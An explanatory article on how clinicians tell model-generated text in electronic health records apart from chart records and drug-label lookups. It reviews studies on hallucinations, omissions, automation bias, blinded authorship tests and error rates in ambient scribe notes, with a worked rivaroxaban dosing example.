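# How clinicians tell AI-generated text from chart records and reference data

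## What kinds of content share a clinician's screen, and how can each go wrong?

An electronic health record is the software a hospital or practice uses to store a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. Clinicians call these contents the chart. For most of its history, the record displayed only what people and laboratory machines had entered. Many hospitals have now added a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text word by word. The model can summarise a chart, draft a note or answer a typed question about a patient. Its output appears in the same window as the chart, sometimes next to material from a public database, and the clinician has to work out where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it.

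Three kinds of content appear on a clinician's screen. Source documents are items in the patient's chart, such as a note, a laboratory result or a medication list, as someone recorded them. A reference lookup is a record the software fetches from an authoritative database outside the chart, such as a drug label or a diagnosis code. Model-generated text is any wording an LLM composed, including its summaries and paraphrases of real records. A model's paraphrase of a cardiologist's letter counts as model-generated text even when every fact in it is right.

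Different people are responsible for each kind of content. Whoever signed a source document, or the laboratory that ran the test, is responsible for it. The manufacturer that wrote a drug label and the regulator that approved it are responsible for the label, though it also matters where the copy on the screen came from. DailyMed, a free US database of drug labels, publishes the labelling that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview*, the library does not review this content before publication, the FDA may not have verified it, and it may differ from the latest version that the FDA approved. No particular person is responsible for a sentence that the model has just produced. A developer trained the model and a hospital chose its instructions, but nobody read that sentence before the clinician did.

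Chart records can contain unchecked errors, which makes them an imperfect standard for checking other content. A medication list can include a drug the patient no longer takes, and a diagnosis can be copied and pasted from note to note. A signed note may also have begun as the draft of an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, 32% of the 141 scribe users reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant-to-critical implications. Those figures cover only the errors that the doctors noticed. Charts also give incomplete provenance, the record of where a statement came from, who or what wrote it, and who checked it. A note normally shows its author and time, but rarely which lines anyone verified.

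### How widely clinicians use these tools

US hospitals have adopted generative AI, which includes LLMs, faster than they planned. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 nonfederal hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. Those plans would have brought the share to a little over half by the end of 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put the actual 2025 figure at 77%, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals.

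Ambient scribes account for most of that growth, and 73% of hospitals had them. Tools that summarise the existing chart were less common, at 33% of hospitals for nursing handoffs and 26% for transfers of care. Richwine and colleagues did not have a separate category for assistants that answer free questions about a chart, so the national number of those is unclear. They also counted hospitals, so a hospital where only one clinic uses a tool may count the same as one where everybody does.

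In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI tool in use. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), put the share who use AI in their practices at 81%. That is too high, because the 81% in the full results covers "awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. From 2024 to early 2026, the share of physicians who use AI to generate chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%, and the share who use AI summaries of research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. So a fair number of doctors now read model-generated text about their patients, and more read model-generated text about the reference literature.

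British figures are lower. In the August 2025 survey, 14% of 1,003 GPs used ambient scribes. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* cites another 2025 survey, of 1,005 UK GPs, in which one in four used generative AI tools and 95% of those users reported no professional training. It also notes that such surveys have mostly measured adoption and attitudes, and rarely what clinicians do to verify the output.

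### How an assistant assembles a reply

When a clinician types a question into an assistant built into the record, the model receives only material that has been selected from the chart. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford built for its own hospitals. The user picks a time range and types of data, such as notes, laboratory results and medication orders, and the software gathers the matching items. If the selected material exceeds the LLM's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software splits the material, has the model process the pieces in parallel and combines the partial results.

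Other systems automatically choose passages by their similarity to the question, and a model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

The assistant may then query a database outside the chart. ChatEHR's standing instructions restrict the model to the patient's own notes, but other products also draw on outside knowledge. Shah and colleagues mention one from a scribe vendor that merges chart data with the reference work BMJ Best Practice.

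The model then receives the instructions, the question, the chart passages and any database records as one long text, and writes a reply. It produces copied laboratory values and made-up ones by the same process, and they look alike on the screen unless the software's designers have added something to tell them apart.

### A worked example: one dose, three origins

Take an invented patient, a man of 80 with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. He takes the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 20 mg once a day. The kidneys clear part of the drug, so the right dose depends on how well they work, and the usual measure is creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute. His doctor asks the assistant whether the dose is still right, and this reply appears:

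> Creatinine clearance was 42 mL/min on 2 November. At 50 mL/min or below, the labelled dose in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 15 mg once daily with the evening meal. The current dose of 20 mg is therefore too high. The dose should be 15 mg.

The reply is correct, and its dosing limit matches the adult dosing table in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) for rivaroxaban. But the reply's four sentences come from several sources.

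| Words in the reply | Origin | Who stands behind them |
|---|---|---|
| "42 mL/min on 2 November" | Source document: a result in the chart | The laboratory that measured his creatinine, and whoever entered his weight |
| "current dose of 20 mg" | Source document: the medication list | Whoever last updated the list |
| "50 mL/min or below", "15 mg once daily with the evening meal" | Reference lookup: the drug label | The manufacturer and the FDA |
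| "therefore too high", "Reduce it to 15 mg" | Model-generated text | Nobody, until the doctor accepts it |
| The wording that joins these pieces | Model-generated text | Nobody, until the doctor accepts it |

The last row is easy to overlook. The number comes from the manufacturer's label, which has separate dosing rows for about eight uses of the drug. The software chose the row for use "in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation".

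Suppose the reply adds that a lower dose is also wise "given his gastrointestinal bleed in 2023", but the chart contains no such bleed. This is a hallucination, a statement in model-generated text that its sources do not support. Stanford's team uses the word more narrowly, for claims with no basis in the record, and calls a claim that contradicts the record an inaccuracy. By their count, 719 chart summaries that clinicians requested in autumn 2025 contained on average 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, though half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. A second LLM counted these errors by comparing each summary with passages from the chart, so it would not have counted a mistake copied from the chart. In an earlier pilot, manual review showed that most errors involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrongly inferred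 care plans.

That method would also have missed an omission, which is clinically relevant information that is in the sources but missing from the model-generated text. For example, the medication list might show that the patient started a COVID-19 antiviral containing ritonavir two days ago. Ritonavir raises rivaroxaban levels, and the label advises against the combination. A reply that leaves this out can be dangerous even if everything it says is accurate. A doctor would notice the gap only by opening the medication list or by already knowing about the drug.

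A wrong-source error uses a genuine document that does not answer the question. The same label has a row for treating blood clots in the legs or lungs, which sets the dose for any patient with a clearance of 15 mL/min or more at 15 mg twice daily for 21 days, then 20 mg once daily. An assistant that drew on this row could report that 20 mg is the labelled maintenance dose at a clearance of 42 and that no change is needed. A link under the sentence would open the current official label at the correct table, so the doctor would have to notice that the row concerns another disease.

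A passage from an outdated source can be on the right subject but no longer correct. A clearance of 58 mL/min from fourteen months earlier would make 20 mg the labelled dose. Reference documents also go out of date. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2011) for the same drug advised against using it for atrial fibrillation below a clearance of 15 mL/min. The FDA's 2026 dosing table has no cut-off for atrial fibrillation and lists 15 mg for every clearance of 50 or below, with a footnote that the studies did not include patients with a clearance under 30. The two versions agree at this patient's clearance of 42, so the error would not show until his kidneys got much worse. The pages of the 2011 file carry the notice "This label may not be the latest approved by FDA", but software that extracts only the dosing paragraph could easily omit it.

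The chart itself can also be wrong. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates a man's creatinine clearance as (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL). For an 80-year-old man who weighs 63 kg and has a creatinine of 1.25 mg/dL, the result is 42 mL/min. If the chart still holds his weight from before his illness, 78 kg, the result is 52 mL/min and the labelled dose becomes 20 mg. Every phrase in the reply would match its source, but the patient would get too much anticoagulant.

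### Three abilities that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether clinicians "can tell" have tested at least three different abilities: recognising whether a person or a model wrote the text, detecting whether a statement is wrong, and judging whether the source on display supports the statement.

A doctor reading the rivaroxaban reply may know that "no change is needed" came from the model and accept it anyway. A pharmacist who knows the atrial fibrillation doses by heart will spot the mistake without considering who wrote the sentence or opening a link. Checking whether the sources support a statement doesn't settle whether it is true, either. The correct dose, "15 mg once daily", might carry a link to the clot-treatment row, which does not support it. With the outdated weight in the chart, a careful reader who checks both sources will find full support for a dose that is wrong.

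Clinicians can know whose idea they are looking at and still end up with a worse answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave physicians a GPT-4 system whose summary table marked whether each diagnosis came from the clinician, the AI or both. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's view, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians saw these marks in every case, including the 12 where scores fell. The trial did not test the display without the marks, so it cannot show whether they helped.

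### Relying on the model, and remembering what it wrote

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even against one's own correct judgement. It also includes failing to act because the system raised no alert, as with the missing ritonavir warning. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often clinicians switch to the model's answer when they were first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep their own answer when they were first right and the model was wrong. A doctor who always agrees with the model scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure can hide.

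These ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and predate LLMs by decades. Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), supplied the idea of calibration, which means that trust should match what the machine can do, and that both too much and too little cause harm. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. These conditions are common in an ordinary clinic. In a small study of 12 clinicians working through complex written cases, Rahdari, Shaikh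 and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, saw participants scan the model's output, pick out one confirming cue and move on. This habit is risky when a reply mixes copied data with generated advice, because a clinician may confirm a copied laboratory value and then trust the recommendation next to it without checking it.

Clinicians may also misremember where a piece of information came from. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the way people work out the source of something they remember. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the main theory, which holds that memories include no direct record of their source. People infer it from the qualities of the memory, such as how much sensory detail it has, what time and place go with it, and whether they recall the mental effort of producing the idea themselves. Most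 of these judgements are quick, and they go wrong more often when the possible sources resemble each other. The theory rests on laboratory experiments that did not involve health records, so applying it here is a prediction. When a result, a labelled dose and a recommendation appear together in the same typeface and tone, the doctor has few differences to help her remember which was which. Writing her note an hour later, she may sincerely recall that the label called for a change in this patient's dose, when the model produced that conclusion.

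## Can clinicians recognise AI-written text by reading it?

A doctor who has forgotten where a sentence came from, or who opens a letter from another hospital, can judge whether AI wrote the text only from its wording. To test how well clinicians can do this, researchers mix human-written and model-generated texts, remove the names and ask clinicians which is which. These blinded authorship tests measure only whether clinicians can recognise AI-written text.

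In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) gave nine medical readers 100 reports each, half in English and half in French. People wrote half of the reports, and Phi-4, a fairly small model that anyone can download, wrote the rest. The readers were right about 60% of the time, a little better than guessing (p = 0.04), and did about equally well in both languages. It isn't clear how experienced they were, because the abstract describes the panel as four certified physicians and five residents, but the methods section lists five master's students instead of residents.

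The human-written reports were published case reports and sample transcripts from a public website, not hospital records, and the French transcripts were software translations of the English. For the other half, an LLM extracted the clinical facts from human-written reports and Phi-4 wrote new reports from those facts. Rouhizadeh and colleagues think that real notes, with their shorthand and clipped grammar, would be easier to tell from a model's prose. They also call 60% an upper bound, because the readers could rate reports for quality before the authorship test and might have learned to recognise the model's style. The first point would raise the figure for ordinary notes and the second would lower it, so it could be above or below 60%.

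Doctors did no better with real hospital notes. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), Burn, Zwick and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on German-language notes from a Swiss hospital, using 1,000 to 2,000 examples for each of three common reasons for admission. Four outside physicians judged 60 notes each, half of them generated, and were right 51.7% of the time. They recognised 35.0% of the generated notes and 68.3% of the human-written ones. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), two physicians did about as badly with an early clinical model, GatorTronGPT, recognising 36.7% of 30 synthetic notes and 61.7% of 30 notes by physicians.

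Replies to patients seemed easier to recognise. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, surveyed 49 primary care clinicians, about a third of them physicians and the rest advanced practice providers. Each read 20 patient messages with one reply to each, ten written by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The doctors' replies came from a real patient portal, the website where patients write to their doctors, with identifying words replaced. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the GPT-3.5 replies and 50% of the doctors' replies. The survey closed in January 2024, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

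*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, but on research abstracts rather than clinical records. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists, seven of them residents, read the 45 AI abstracts and the 15 originals. Excluding 14 "unsure" answers out of 480, they correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones.

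### Why percent correct misleads

Some readers suspect AI more readily than others, and the percentage they get right reflects both this tendency and their ability to tell AI text from human text. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) asked five doctors to judge whether each of 125 reports on lower-back MRI scans was written by a human or by AI. Radiologists had written 104 and ChatGPT-4o had written 21. A radiology resident and a general practitioner both got 65.6% right, but the resident recognised only 3 of the 21 generated reports, while the general practitioner recognised 17 and also mistook 39 genuine reports for AI. Because most of the reports were human-written, answering "human" every time would have scored 83.2%, higher than three of the five doctors.

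Two rates separate ability from lean. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that readers call AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that they call AI. For readers who can't tell the difference, the two rates are equal, however suspicious they are. Psychologists combine them in the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means readers can't tell the texts apart. If half the texts are AI-written and readers favour neither answer, a d′ of 1 means they classify 69% of the texts correctly, and a d′ of 2 means 84%.

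The urologists' hit rate was 49.3%. They correctly identified 62.4% of the human abstracts, so their false-alarm rate was 37.6%. The corresponding z-scores are −0.02 and −0.32, which give a d′ of about 0.3. For the message readers, the rates are 73% and 50%, the z-scores are 0.61 and 0, and d′ is about 0.6. With no bias toward either answer, readers with these d′ values would be right roughly 56% and 62% of the time, respectively. The message readers' 73% hit rate alone greatly overstates their ability, because they also attributed half of the doctors' replies to GPT.

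Hack and colleagues report that the urologists were right significantly more often about human abstracts than about AI ones (p = 0.011). This gap shows a lean towards answering "human", since readers without one would be right equally often about both. The urologists' 49.3% therefore isn't quite pure guessing, because people who guessed "AI" at that rate would also have said it of 49.3% of the human abstracts.

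In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), British primary care doctors judged summaries of simulated patient records, half written by GPT-4 and half by clinicians. The doctors identified the author correctly 89.8% of the time, a far higher rate than in the other studies.

| Test | Human-written texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
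|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* | Physicians' clinical notes | 36.7% | 38.3% | 0.0 |
| Burn and colleagues | Real discharge notes | 35.0% | 31.7% | 0.1 |
| Hack and colleagues | Published research abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.3 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Real replies to patients, reworded for privacy | 73% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Zanardo and colleagues | Real MRI reports | 14% to 90%, by reader | 0% to 38%, by reader | −0.4 to 2.0 for four readers |
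| Shemtob and colleagues | Summaries of simulated records | 88.1% | 4.8% | 2.8 |

The fifth reader of the MRI reports raised no false alarms, so the formula gives no finite d′ for that person. The other rows pool all the readers in a study, which hides differences between them. Rouhizadeh and colleagues published only overall accuracy. Their figure of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 if their readers favoured neither answer.

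### What gives a text away

Shemtob and colleagues' readers had unusual advantages. They were seven doctors who had co-authored the paper, written the simulated records and the human summaries, and attended two workshops on the method. Each reader also saw both summaries of a given record. GPT-4 ran on default settings, and its output did little to imitate a busy doctor's writing. Readers agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for clinicians' summaries, but only 40.5% for GPT-4's. Padding is an easy clue, but the readers were not asked which clues they had used.

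The MRI reports had a similar weakness. ChatGPT-4o wrote its reports from scenarios the research team had made up, and all five doctors rated them clearly lower than the radiologists' reports. The orthopaedic surgeon, who reads such reports as part of the job, recognised 19 of the 21. By contrast, Burn and colleagues' model was trained on the hospital's own notes, and readers could hardly tell its text from the staff's.

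Developers can remove many of these clues. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* that GPT-4o used standard medical abbreviations inconsistently in a pilot, which might have revealed that its summaries were AI-generated. They added an abbreviation guide to the model's instructions. A doctor who recognises AI text by spelled-out terms such as "shortness of breath" would lose that clue after one change to a hospital's settings.

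The clues also differ between models. Calculated from the urologists' answers, d′ is about 0.5 for GPT-5.5, 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash and less than 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The urologists judged Claude's abstracts to be human-written 60.0% of the time, compared with 62.4% for human abstracts. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from the other models or human writers, and Hack and colleagues suspect that this made its writing seem mechanical. These differences are uncertain because the study had only eight readers. When Hack and colleagues excluded one urologist who had often answered "unsure", the comparisons of human abstracts with GPT's and Gemini's became statistically significant, while the result for Claude stayed the same.

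The urologists said that they looked for generic wording and a lack of clinical detail, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Accuracy was about 50% across the middle of the five-point confidence scale. The urologists agreed on which abstracts to suspect only about as often as expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.009), so asking a second colleague would have added very little.

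Clinical training may not help much in recognising AI-written text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 392 members of the US public correctly classified about 65% of AI replies to patients and the same share of human replies. This gives a d′ of nearly 0.8, slightly higher than that of the clinicians in Kaur and colleagues' survey. The two groups read different messages, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

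### Software that detects AI text

Rouhizadeh and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the same kind of reports that their nine readers had judged. They fine-tuned a language model called EuroBERT on 1,474 reports in each language and tested it on 316 others, and it was right 98% of the time. The classifier appears to have used many small differences in vocabulary, none of which is enough on its own to identify a machine-written report. Removing all the punctuation lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

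The 98% figure applies only to text from Phi-4, which produced all the machine-written reports in both training and testing through the same procedure. The classifier may therefore have learned patterns specific to Phi-4 and little about AI text in general. The experiment doesn't show how it would do with Claude, GPT or a later version of Phi. Detection tools have a poorer record outside such matched tests. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (2025), which concerned essay answers by medical students, assessors were right about authorship 53% of the time, and one who used AI detection tools had little success with them. Hack and colleagues cite an orthopaedic study in which both commercial detectors and human reviewers failed.

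A test set with equal numbers of human and AI reports also makes a detector look more reliable than it would be where AI text is less common. If a hospital received 1,000 letters, 50 of them written by a model, and the classifier made mistakes on 2% of each kind, it would flag 49 of the 50 AI letters and 19 of the 950 human ones. More than a quarter of the 68 flagged letters would be ones that doctors had written unaided.

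Hospital text often has more than one author, as in the rivaroxaban reply or a scribe's draft that a doctor has partly corrected. All these tests, of both people and software, used documents with a single author, so they can't show whether anyone could pick out one generated sentence in a mixed text.

### The detectability paradox

Developers want model-generated reports to read as well as a doctor's, but Rouhizadeh and colleagues argue from their results that the better the reports read, the less able clinicians are to tell that a model wrote them. Clinicians who can't tell won't know which text needs extra checking, so hallucinations can pass into the record. The researchers call this the detectability paradox and conclude that hospitals must add automated detection to human review.

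Some evidence suggests that better AI-written text is harder to recognise. Doctors rated Burn and colleagues' fine-tuned model the highest of the models in that study, and almost nobody could pick out its notes, whereas most readers recognised the poorly rated MRI reports. Rouhizadeh and colleagues' evidence for a trend is thin. They note that readers did worse on case reports, which Phi-4 reproduced more faithfully, than on transcripts, but the difference was only a point or two and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

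AI-written text can be good and still have a recognisable style. Shemtob and colleagues' readers gave GPT-4's summaries 7.00 out of 10 and the clinicians' 7.39, but still recognised nearly nine in ten of GPT-4's. The urologists rated Claude's and Gemini's abstracts about equally and as highly as human ones, but recognised Gemini's more often. GatorTronGPT's notes, from 2023, were already as hard to recognise as any AI text tested since, so the tests don't show that AI text has become steadily harder to recognise.

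There is less evidence that recognising AI text leads clinicians to check it. None of these experiments measured whether readers who recognised AI text examined it more closely or found more of its errors. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some physicians ended up with worse answers even though the display marked the AI's diagnoses. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study by their group in which clinicians recognised most of the generated summaries but trusted them about as much as the physicians' own.

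In practice, the paradox also applies to fewer situations than it seems to. A doctor who types a question into a chart assistant knows that a model wrote the answer, and she can learn the same about a draft from a label. Recognising AI text by its style matters most when the text is read outside the program that produced it and the label is missing.

### If the text is accurate, does its author matter?

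One reply to the paradox is that patients need correct records, whoever writes them. If a model's summaries are as accurate as a doctor's, failing to recognise them does no particular harm. A good number of the relevant blinded comparisons favour the model or find little difference.

Golchini and colleagues report the largest advantage for AI. Emergency physicians often open a note with a "one-liner", a sentence that gives the patient's background and the reason for the visit. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared physician-written one-liners from 99 visits with GPT-4o's versions. On a five-point scale, they rated GPT-4o's versions 4.18 for accuracy and the originals 3.40. They preferred GPT-4o's version in 50 cases and the original in 38, and had no preference in 11.

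The comparison favoured the model, as the authors explain. The original physicians could include what the patient had just told them, while the model had only earlier notes, and the reviewers checked both sentences against those notes. A true detail from the bedside could therefore look invented. The authors excluded 12 cases in which the two sentences concerned different complaints, but they still regard the remaining difference as an upper bound.

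Mehri and colleagues compared 292 pairs of Dutch discharge summaries, with one in each pair written by a physician and the other by GPT-4o inside the hospital's record system. Correctness ratings were almost the same, with a median of 5 out of 5 for both. The model's summaries were less complete, and both reviewers trusted them in 85.3% of cases, against 95.5% for the physicians'. However, the reviewers did not have the patient's full record, so they could notice a contradiction or an implausible claim but would have rated a plausible false statement as correct. They identified no hallucinations, whereas Shah and colleagues found some in another tool's summaries by comparing them with the chart.

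Shemtob and colleagues' doctors did have access to the whole simulated record. They found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', which is the most direct support here for equal accuracy. In one error, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was getting worse. In the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test for control had not yet been done. But the readers recognised who had written most of the summaries, so the ratings were not effectively blind, and the readers' opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

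*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) measured how much physicians edited model-written and physician-written accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. The editors changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Less editing suggests better writing, but these percentages don't show how many errors the editors missed.

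Other comparisons favoured physicians' text. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored 4.90 for correctness and the model's 4.52, with a similar gap for patient safety. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), Phadke, Suresh and colleagues had ten clinicians rate the concluding sections of 200 cancer scan reports. Radiologists liked a general-purpose model's versions much less than the originals. Independent radiologists had no preference between the originals and versions from a model fine-tuned on the hospital's data, though several of the paper's authors work for Rad AI, an AI company. The answer seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the document, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result.

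Model-generated text is not always less accurate than a clinician's, so an AI summary is not dangerous simply because readers fail to recognise it. But even when average accuracy is equal, it is useful to know who wrote a summary, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. In Golchini and colleagues' early trials, GPT-4o presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Adding examples to its instructions made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. The physicians more often left out a key detail. Readers therefore have reason to check the dates first if they know a model wrote the summary, and can ring the author if they know it was a colleague.

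## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI-generated notes and advice?

Hospitals rely on doctors to keep a model's mistakes out of the chart by reading and correcting its draft notes and summaries before signing them. Measuring how well this works requires counting the errors in the drafts and the errors that remain after signing. Researchers have mostly published counts of errors in the drafts, and their figures vary enormously.

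### How many errors there are to catch

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. Fifty-seven consultations were recorded UK primary care sessions between real clinicians and actors, 45 were US outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude and GPT-5.5 then both tried to refute each of those, and a third model decided when they disagreed. After this check, 618 errors remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

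Some of these errors could harm patients. In one consultation the doctor specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that had not taken place, since the consultations were by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

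Fox and colleagues then recounted the errors in a sample of 115 notes using a different standard. Under the original instruction, a model had to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the new one, Claude had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor. With the same model, notes and transcripts, the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. GPT-5.5 alone, under the strict instruction, found at least one error in 54.8% of notes.

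There is no outside standard for deciding which figure is right. The lenient instruction is closer to what a hospital asks of the doctor who signs, and the two clinicians who checked samples of the results seemed to apply something like it. One confirmed 20 of 21 surviving errors and the other 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Fox and colleagues concede that clinicians may simply tend to agree when asked to confirm an error.

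The scribes also had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Without those two classes of error, the strict figure for all 565 notes drops to 24.8%.

Doctors who reviewed their own notes reported fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short survey about 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of those notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and material that came from the visit but was inaccurate or misattributed in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68% of the notes. In 5.3%, they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

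These figures count only the errors the physicians noticed. They reviewed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the reviews came more than 21 hours after. They relied on their memory of the conversation, so a physician who had forgotten whether the patient mentioned poor sleep could easily miss an invented sentence about it. Most physicians reviewed fewer than the 20 notes the organisers had asked for, and the 356 they reviewed may not be typical of the rest.

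Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes a model that named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, when summarizing a call about a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. Neither doctor on the call had mentioned the diagnosis, so the raters labelled it a hallucination, though they did not report it as inaccurate. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is different from fabrication. When a vendor's researchers relabelled clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the share of notes they flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, according to Fox and colleagues. Under the most literal rule, "therefore too high" in the rivaroxaban reply would count as a hallucination, because neither the chart nor the drug label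 contains that conclusion.

An error rate that looks negligible per sentence can still affect many notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe software, cites hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. If hallucinations were scattered at random, the chance that a 30-sentence note contained at least one would be 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would make the true share of affected notes lower. In the same data, 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management.

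Some errors come from the way researchers set up the test. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise notes from 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. The notes came from a research database that strips out identifying details, and GPT-4 often filled the gaps with invented details, which account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. The most dangerous hallucination in the study, a probable stroke in a patient whose diagnosis was migraine, arose this way and would be less likely in a working hospital, where the model receives the complete note.

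Newer models seem to hallucinate less. In a Stanford pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital discharge summaries. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. The news summary in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the errors as rare, which fits the hallucinations better than the omissions. Physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 summaries and a likelihood of moderate harm in one, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

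| Source of the figures | Text | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict | 115 scribe notes | AI models that rejected any doubtful error | An error in 27.8% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient | The same 115 notes | One AI model that kept anything worth correcting | An error in 96.5% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 scribe notes | The physicians who had seen the patients | Omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% |
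| Williams and colleagues | 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency notes | Emergency medicine residents with the original note | Omissions in 47%, hallucinations in 42% |
| *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* | 100 discharge summaries in the Stanford pilot | Physicians | Omissions in 25%, hallucinations in 2% |
| O´Kane and colleagues | Sentences in model-written notes | Doctors | Omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences, hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences |

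Many of the people who publish these figures have a stake in them. Fox and colleagues point out that the sentence-level study came from a team with ties to a vendor. Another vendor reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when it used an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when clinicians reviewed them unaided. Stanford's pilot tested a tool that Stanford researchers had developed. Fox and colleagues evaluated no product of their own and published their prompts and findings. They are independent of the scribe vendors but may still have a commercial interest, since their lead author lists an address at Composo, an AI company.

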